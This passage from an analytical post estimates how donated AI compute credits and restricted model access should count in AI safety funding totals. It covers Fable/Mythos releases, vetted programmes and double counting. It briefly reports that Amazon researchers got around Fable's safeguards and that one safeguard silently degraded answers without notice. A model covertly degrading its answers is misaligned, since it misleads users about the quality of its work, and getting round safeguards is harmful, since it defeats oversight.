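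One researcher, however, used about 2 million tokens on interpretability work with small models without being blocked. Another tried to reproduce a reported refusal and triggered the safeguard only when Fable wrote about spiking neural networks. These networks imitate brain cells, so a filter meant for biology may have been responsible. The same topic caused no block through the API. The safeguards sometimes stopped ordinary research, but there are too few comments to estimate how often.

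Anthropic's figures do not show how much its safeguards interfere with safety research, because they are averages over all customers. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) took effect in under 5% of sessions. It estimated that a separate safeguard, which restricted help with developing frontier models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). If safety researchers sent 0.1% of requests and all the affected ones were theirs, that safeguard would affect 30% of their requests.

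That safeguard originally made Fable's answers worse without any notice to the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made it visible (Willison, 2026). One person who replied to Nardo had stopped using Fable for this kind of work for fear of silent sabotage. A deliberately worse answer is arguably more harmful than a refusal, because a researcher cannot tell whether the idea or the answer is at fault.

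The longest reply agreed with Nardo and added that most good safety work will probably happen outside the leading company when it matters most. Even staff at AI companies should therefore care about outside access, since their employer may fall behind or may restrict its best model to a few people. But the reply considered access for studying models about as important as access for using them, and equal access to the finished product would not include the deeper access that studying them often requires.

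OpenAI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for METR's pre-release evaluation, but Nardo pointed out that permission to study a model in this way might not include permission to use it to speed up METR's own research. A METR researcher wrote that having to work under Fable's safeguards at all times would make it much harder to measure AI's ability to do AI research. Another reply said that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its safeguards.

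The sharpest disagreement was over whether companies would withhold their best models. Nardo thought it plausible that the models of mid-2026 would be the last that almost anyone could buy. One researcher asked how companies could keep increasing revenue without selling better models. Nardo put the chance at perhaps 10%, and suggested that companies could find more customers for existing models, show new ones privately to investors or get money from the government. Another reply described a less drastic possibility, in which companies keep selling cheaper and better models but reserve the largest for themselves.

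### What companies have released since

Anthropic's releases are a useful test because Nardo wrote during a dispute over them. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that protect important software. On June 9 it put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic trained a new safety filter, which also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Fable returned on July 1, the day Nardo's post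 appeared.

Two more versions have gone on general sale since then.

| Release | Model | Who can use it | Price per million input and output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | More than $20 and $100 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 and $50 |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | $10 and $50 |
| By early October | Fable 5.1 | Anyone | $10 and $50 |
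| By early October | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted US organisations | No figure |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Anyone | $8 and $40 |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 and $40 |

So far, companies have kept selling better models, as the sceptics predicted. Prices have also fallen, though Nardo expected them to rise. The price per token understates the fall. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that cheaper reuse of stored text cut the cost of typical work by about 25% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, even though the main prices stayed the same. But Nardo's argument was mostly about later and stronger models, and five months of releases cannot rule out a longer delay in 2028.

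The releases also give some idea of how much researchers lose when access is delayed. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7%, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Fable 5, released in June, therefore solved only a third as many of these tasks as Fable 5.2, released in November. This is a measured difference, although the share of tasks solved is not the same as research speed.

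Government review could lengthen future delays, because testing before release takes time, or shorten them by preventing another sudden suspension. Anthropic has promised US agencies earlier access to models that matter for national security, along with a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

### Vetted-user programmes

Outsiders can apply for access to Mythos through two Anthropic programmes, the Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biomedical researchers. The cyber programme has had three levels of access since October 6, 2026. OpenAI has also been vetting security researchers and organisations for access to its less restricted models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

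Neither of Anthropic's programmes is for AI safety research. In June the company planned to give priority in later Glasswing expansions to "safety testers", among others, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists only the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes. A safety group that tests whether AI agents can break into computers might qualify for the first. A group that wants help training small models for an interpretability experiment has no obvious programme to apply to, because the safeguard restricting its work concerns AI development. The improvements announced with Fable 5.1 covered only cybersecurity and biology. They reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool.

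Vetting makes little difference to much safety research. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and they score 74.6% and 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Researchers whose requests do not trigger the safeguards therefore gain almost nothing from being vetted. They remain behind the companies' staff mainly because they cannot use unreleased models and can afford less computing.

Donors cannot easily get outside groups through vetting by giving them money. Senior employees at AI companies told Nardo that these groups should prepare by improving their security. Nardo was doubtful, because Anthropic had chosen Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, and the export controls then made nationality decisive. A group with excellent security could have failed both tests. LessWrong's *Third-party model access* lists Nardo's follow-up from the next day, titled "I can't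 think of great interventions for ensuring third-party model access".

### What a dollar of credits buys

The example grant pays for any model the company sells to the public, so the grant's usefulness depends on what the company releases before the credits expire. Suppose the laboratory spends the whole grant on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench-Science, and an attempt costs $25 on Fable 5. An attempt with the same number of tokens would cost $20 on Fable 5.2.

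| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for $50,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Share solved | 24.7% | 74.6% |
| Tasks solved | 494 | 1,865 |

At list price, the grant adds $50,000 to the total whichever model it is spent on, but it pays for nearly four times as many solved tasks on the newer model. The newer model's lower price allows only a quarter more attempts, and the rest of the gain comes from the model being better. Adjusting the total for changes in token prices would therefore miss most of the difference.

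A cash grant spent on Fable would buy the same work, so this is not a reason to value credits below cash. Credits are worth less than cash when a model becomes unavailable. Fable was suspended for 19 days, about 5% of a twelve-month grant. During that time, a laboratory with cash could have switched to the best model from any other company, while one with Anthropic credits had to use a weaker Claude model or wait.

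List prices do not reflect the value of vetted access, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same per token. For a control researcher whose requests keep triggering Fable's safeguards, $50,000 of Mythos credits might pay for a whole project that the same amount of Fable credits could not. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and said that vetted defenders would later get access to Mythos-class models. Once vetted, a recipient could use credits with the same face value for work that Fable blocks.

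An entry for credits should list the models they cover, the period in which the recipient can use them, and any safeguards that block the planned work. It should not multiply the dollar value by a score for model quality, because the right multiplier would depend on what each laboratory was trying to do. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of tasks solved rose by 22 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science but by only about 6 on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

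## How much the choice of rule changes the total

The example grant adds between $0 and $50,000 to a resource total, depending on the rule. The choice of rule matters more for a whole field's total when the field receives more credits relative to cash.

### The whole field

The thirteen funders in Manifund's table expected to give $1,852 million in 2026, before removing any overlap between them. Companies' credit programmes do not publish how much they award in total, so suppose that they give $50 million a year at face value, or a thousand grants like the example. The calculation needs three more assumptions:

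- None of the $50 million is already in the funders' figures.
- The average grant resembles the example grant, including its invented rates for expired credits, discounts and tokens the laboratory would have bought anyway.
- The companies' machines are idle, and serving the tokens costs them 40% of list price.

| Rule | Share of face value | Credits add | Total | Increase over cash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
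| Leave credits out | 0% | $0 | $1,852M | none |
| List price, all credits announced | 100% | $50M | $1,902M | 2.7% |
| List price, credits used, after a comparable buyer's discount | 60% | $30M | $1,882M | 1.6% |
| Donor's cost | 32% | $16M | $1,868M | 0.9% |
| Worth to the laboratory | 37.5% | $19M | $1,871M | 1.0% |

The highest and lowest totals differ by 2.7%. On 80,000 Hours' scale, that changes the neglectedness score by about 0.02 points.

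Other uncertainties could change the total by more than the choice of rule does. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and if a tenth of it went to risks other than AI, the total would fall by $100 million, twice the face value of all the credits. The known overlap between funders is about $11 million, nearly as much as the $14 million difference between the 60% and 32% rows.

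The choice of rule would matter more if companies donated far more credits. They would have to give about $286 million a year at face value for the total at list price to be 10% higher than the total at the donor's cost.

### A small subfield

A small research area that runs many experiments on models might receive as much in credits as in cash. Suppose it receives $5 million of each and the other assumptions stay the same.

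| Rule | Total | An extra $1 million raises it by |
|---|---|---|
| Leave credits out | $5.0M | 20% |
| List price, all credits announced | $10.0M | 10% |
| List price, credits used, after discount | $8.0M | 12.5% |
| Donor's cost | $6.6M | 15.2% |
| Worth to the laboratories | $6.9M | 14.5% |

The effect is much bigger because credits make up half of the subfield's support at face value. In general:

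- Fall in the total = credits' share of the face-value total × (1 − share of face value that the rule counts)

Moving from face value to the donor's cost therefore lowers the subfield's total by 34% (50% × 68%) and the whole field's total by 1.8% (2.6% × 68%).

A difference of this size can change where a funder gives. Suppose a second subfield has $7.5 million in cash and no credits, and the funder prefers whichever subfield has less. The first subfield looks more crowded if its credits are valued at either version of list price, but less crowded if they are valued at their cost to the donor or their worth to the laboratories.

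The 60% row seems best for this decision, because the credits pay for experiments that would otherwise have cost the subfield $3 million. But the first subfield could be the better place for cash. At $300,000 per researcher, it can employ at most 16 people, while the second can employ 25. If the first has more tokens than its staff can use well, another salary may achieve more there than in the second, even though the first has the higher total.

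The rule also affects how fast the subfield seems to grow. If its credits doubled to $10 million and its cash stayed the same, the total would rise by 50% at face value, by 27% at the laboratories' valuation, and not at all if only cash were counted. The 27% is probably too high, because laboratories would value the second $5 million of credits less than the first.

The donor's-cost figure is the least stable of the five. The subfield's total would be $5.4 million if serving the tokens cost companies only 10% of list price, and $8 million if their machines were running at full capacity.

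### Computing used by companies' own safety staff

Credits for outsiders may be small compared with the AI that companies let their own safety staff use. A total that covers company spending should include this internal use, even though it is not a gift.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. In October the company's median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), or $600,000 over 250 working days. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 estimate allowed half that amount for each company researcher, including salary, overheads and compute.

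The $2,400 is what a customer would pay, not what OpenAI spends, though the two are easy to confuse. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the median at more than $600 a day "at API prices", which Fortune (2026) reported as "computing costs". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, similarly describes "compute bills" of $23,000 a day for top researchers.

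The number of safety staff is also uncertain. Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Olson did not define a safety role, and Mentat points out that alignment research, policy, and trust and safety are different jobs. The number of technical safety researchers in 2025 may have been as low as 85, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Those figures are estimates based partly on published research, so they could easily be too low.

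The table multiplies both staff numbers by $600,000 and then applies the rates from the example grant.

| How to value the computing | 85 staff | 373 staff |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $51M | $224M |
| List price after a 25% discount | $38M | $168M |
| Marginal cost at 40% of list price | $20M | $90M |
| Marginal cost at 10% of list price | $5M | $22M |

For 373 staff, switching from list price to a marginal cost of 40% of list price removes $134 million, far more than any rule for outside credits changed the field's total. The choice of staff estimate matters even more, since 373 is over four times 85. The estimates differ most for OpenAI, at 15 and about 200.

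A total that includes this computing should also include the people who use it. At $300,000 each, 373 staff would cost about $112 million. Adding the staff and their computing to the funders' $1,852 million gives about $2,188 million with computing at list price, or $2,053 million with computing at a marginal cost of 40% of list price. These totals still leave out the compute that safety teams use to train and test models, because OpenAI's measure covers only coding agents.

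#### Why $600,000 is a rough guide

OpenAI's figure covers every member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, rather than safety staff specifically. A safety researcher who runs agents all day may use much more than the median, while someone who writes policy may use very little. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also work differently.

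Multiplying a median by the number of staff can understate the total, because a few people use far more than the rest. In August, the 90th-percentile researcher at OpenAI used more than $7,000 a day, over ten times the median. If a tenth of researchers used $23,000 a day in October and everyone else used $2,400, the average would be $4,460, and the list-price total for 373 staff would rise from $224 million to about $416 million.

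The $600,000 figure also depends on October being a typical month. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of researchers' usage at API prices had recently been growing at that rate. If it doubled every month in 2026, the median researcher's usage would be worth about $100,000 from January to October and another $300,000 in November and December, so the year's total would depend heavily on the last two months. Growth was probably slower earlier in the year, but October's usage clearly isn't typical of all of 2026.

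#### Whether to use price or cost

Cost fits a total of company spending better, since salaries and rent are also counted at what the company pays. It is hard to decide which cost to use, though. Marginal cost would be right if the machines would otherwise sit idle, but OpenAI's experience in August suggests that they often would not. The week after the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model, the computing it allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the fall.

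If computing can move to another project within a week, the safety team's use of it has an opportunity cost. These figures cover model training, which staff can reschedule more easily than they can resell spare capacity to customers. Still, the figures are a good reason not to value the computing at the price of its electricity.

List price is useful for a different purpose, working out what an outside group would need to match a company's staff. Twenty outside researchers would need $12 million a year to buy as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher used in October. The company would also have to sell them the models its staff were using.

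Another option is to value the agents by what their users would give up for them. The Rundown AI reports an OpenAI survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten would give up four people, who at $300,000 a year each would cost $300,000 over three months. The other six would use about $900,000 of agents at list price, so the agents would be worth a third of that to the team.

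This depends on pay. If each person cost $900,000 a year, the agents would be worth their full list price. The respondents also did not have to give up any colleagues.

None of these valuations measures how much research the agents produce. Staff complained to OpenAI about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". A token also costs the same whether the attempt it is spent on fails or succeeds.

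### Double counting

Counting the same support twice can distort a total as much as choosing the wrong rule. Compute is easy to double-count because a foundation may pay for it, a company may supply it and a laboratory may report using it.

A total that includes both Coefficient Giving's grant for Epoch AI's compute budget and the computing that the grant buys counts the same resource twice. The same mistake can happen when an AI company publishes how much safety researchers use its models without separating free credits from usage the researchers paid for with grants.

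Gifts that pass through another organisation cause a similar problem. Epoch AI lists a $200,000 gift from Leopold Aschenbrenner in January 2025, awarded through Manifund. Someone who added individual donors to Manifund's table could count the gift twice, once under each name.

Fellowships can be counted twice, as company spending and as grants. An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 of compute over four months, which might enter the total both as part of Anthropic's safety budget and as support for an outside researcher. The error would be larger if someone counted the fellow as staff and used OpenAI's median of $600,000 a year. Four months at that rate is $200,000, and adding the actual $60,000 would bring the entry to $260,000.

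A public programme's total may include gifts from companies. If the Alignment Project's £27 million already includes the contributions from Amazon and OpenAI, adding them separately would count them twice and raise the total to £37.6 million.

| Support | Entries that overlap | Sum of the entries | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's compute budget | Grant of $600,000, computing of $600,000 | $1.2M | $600,000 |
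| One Anthropic fellow | Company spending of $60,000, grant of $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| The Alignment Project | Programme of £27M, Amazon's £5M, OpenAI's £5.6M | £37.6M | £27M, if it includes both gifts |

The simplest remedy is to count only what each organisation spends on its own work, not the grants it passes on. If a foundation gives a charity $1 million, and the charity spends $200,000 on staff and grants $800,000 to laboratories, the total should include the charity's $200,000 and the laboratories' $800,000 once they spend it. The total should include donated credits when a laboratory uses them, valued under whichever rule the total follows. Each entry should name the original donor so anyone comparing it with a list of funders can find the overlap.

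This method relies on recipients' records, which are often incomplete. Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more, so a gift the size of the example grant would not appear. Recipients also have to separate gifts from payments for work. Epoch lists its work for AI companies separately from its donations, and aims to charge those companies at least what industry consultants would. If a company paid for such work in credits, the credits would be a fee and should not be counted as a donation.

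### Three ways to report the total

#### One dollar figure with a stated rule

A funder digest could report that AI safety will receive about $1,882 million in 2026, including $30 million in credits valued at the price a comparable buyer would pay. This total is roughly what it would cost to replace the field's current support. It is also the easiest format to use in 80,000 Hours' framework.

People may repeat the number without the rule, as happened when OpenAI's usage "at API prices" became "computing costs". Giving the cash as a subtotal reduces the damage. If the report also gives the face value of the credits, readers who disagree with how the credits were valued can subtract them and apply another rule.

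#### A dollar range

Readers can tell from a range whether the treatment of credits could change a decision. The whole field's total ranges from $1,852 million to $1,902 million, a difference that could hardly affect a comparison with another problem. But the small subfield's range of $5 million to $10 million could change which subfield a donor supports.

The lower end of each range counts only cash, while the upper end also includes the announced value of the credits. No argument for any of the rules supports using the midpoint as the best estimate.

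The donor can get a more useful range by applying one rule and varying only the facts that nobody outside the companies knows. Suppose laboratories use between 60% and 100% of their credits and comparable buyers get a discount of up to 25%. At the price a comparable buyer would pay, the credits are worth between 45% and 100% of face value, which puts the first subfield's total between $7.25 million and $10 million. Almost all of that range is above the second subfield's $7.5 million, so the donor can be fairly confident that the first subfield has more resources.

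#### A dollar figure beside an access table

The third format is for donors who want to know what another dollar would achieve. For the small subfield, the dollar part would show $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits used, and a note would give the credits' face value of $5 million. The access part might look like this (every entry is invented):

| Who has access | Model | What they can see | Time | Publication |
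|---|---|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator | Unreleased model from one company | Answers and raw reasoning | 20 business days, all before release | Company may redact its own private information |
| Two university laboratories | Helpful-only version of a public model | Answers only | 12 months | Company may delay publication by 30 business days |

This table shows that nobody in the subfield has a closed model's activations. Another $1 million for a project that needs them would raise the dollar total by 12.5%, but the project could not start until a company agreed to provide access. If the project needed only answers from a helpful-only model, a donor could offer to fund one of the two laboratories that already have one.

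This format takes the most work and does not produce a single number for ranking subfields. It is probably unnecessary for policy research, which rarely needs special access to models, but worth the effort for evaluations of closed models.
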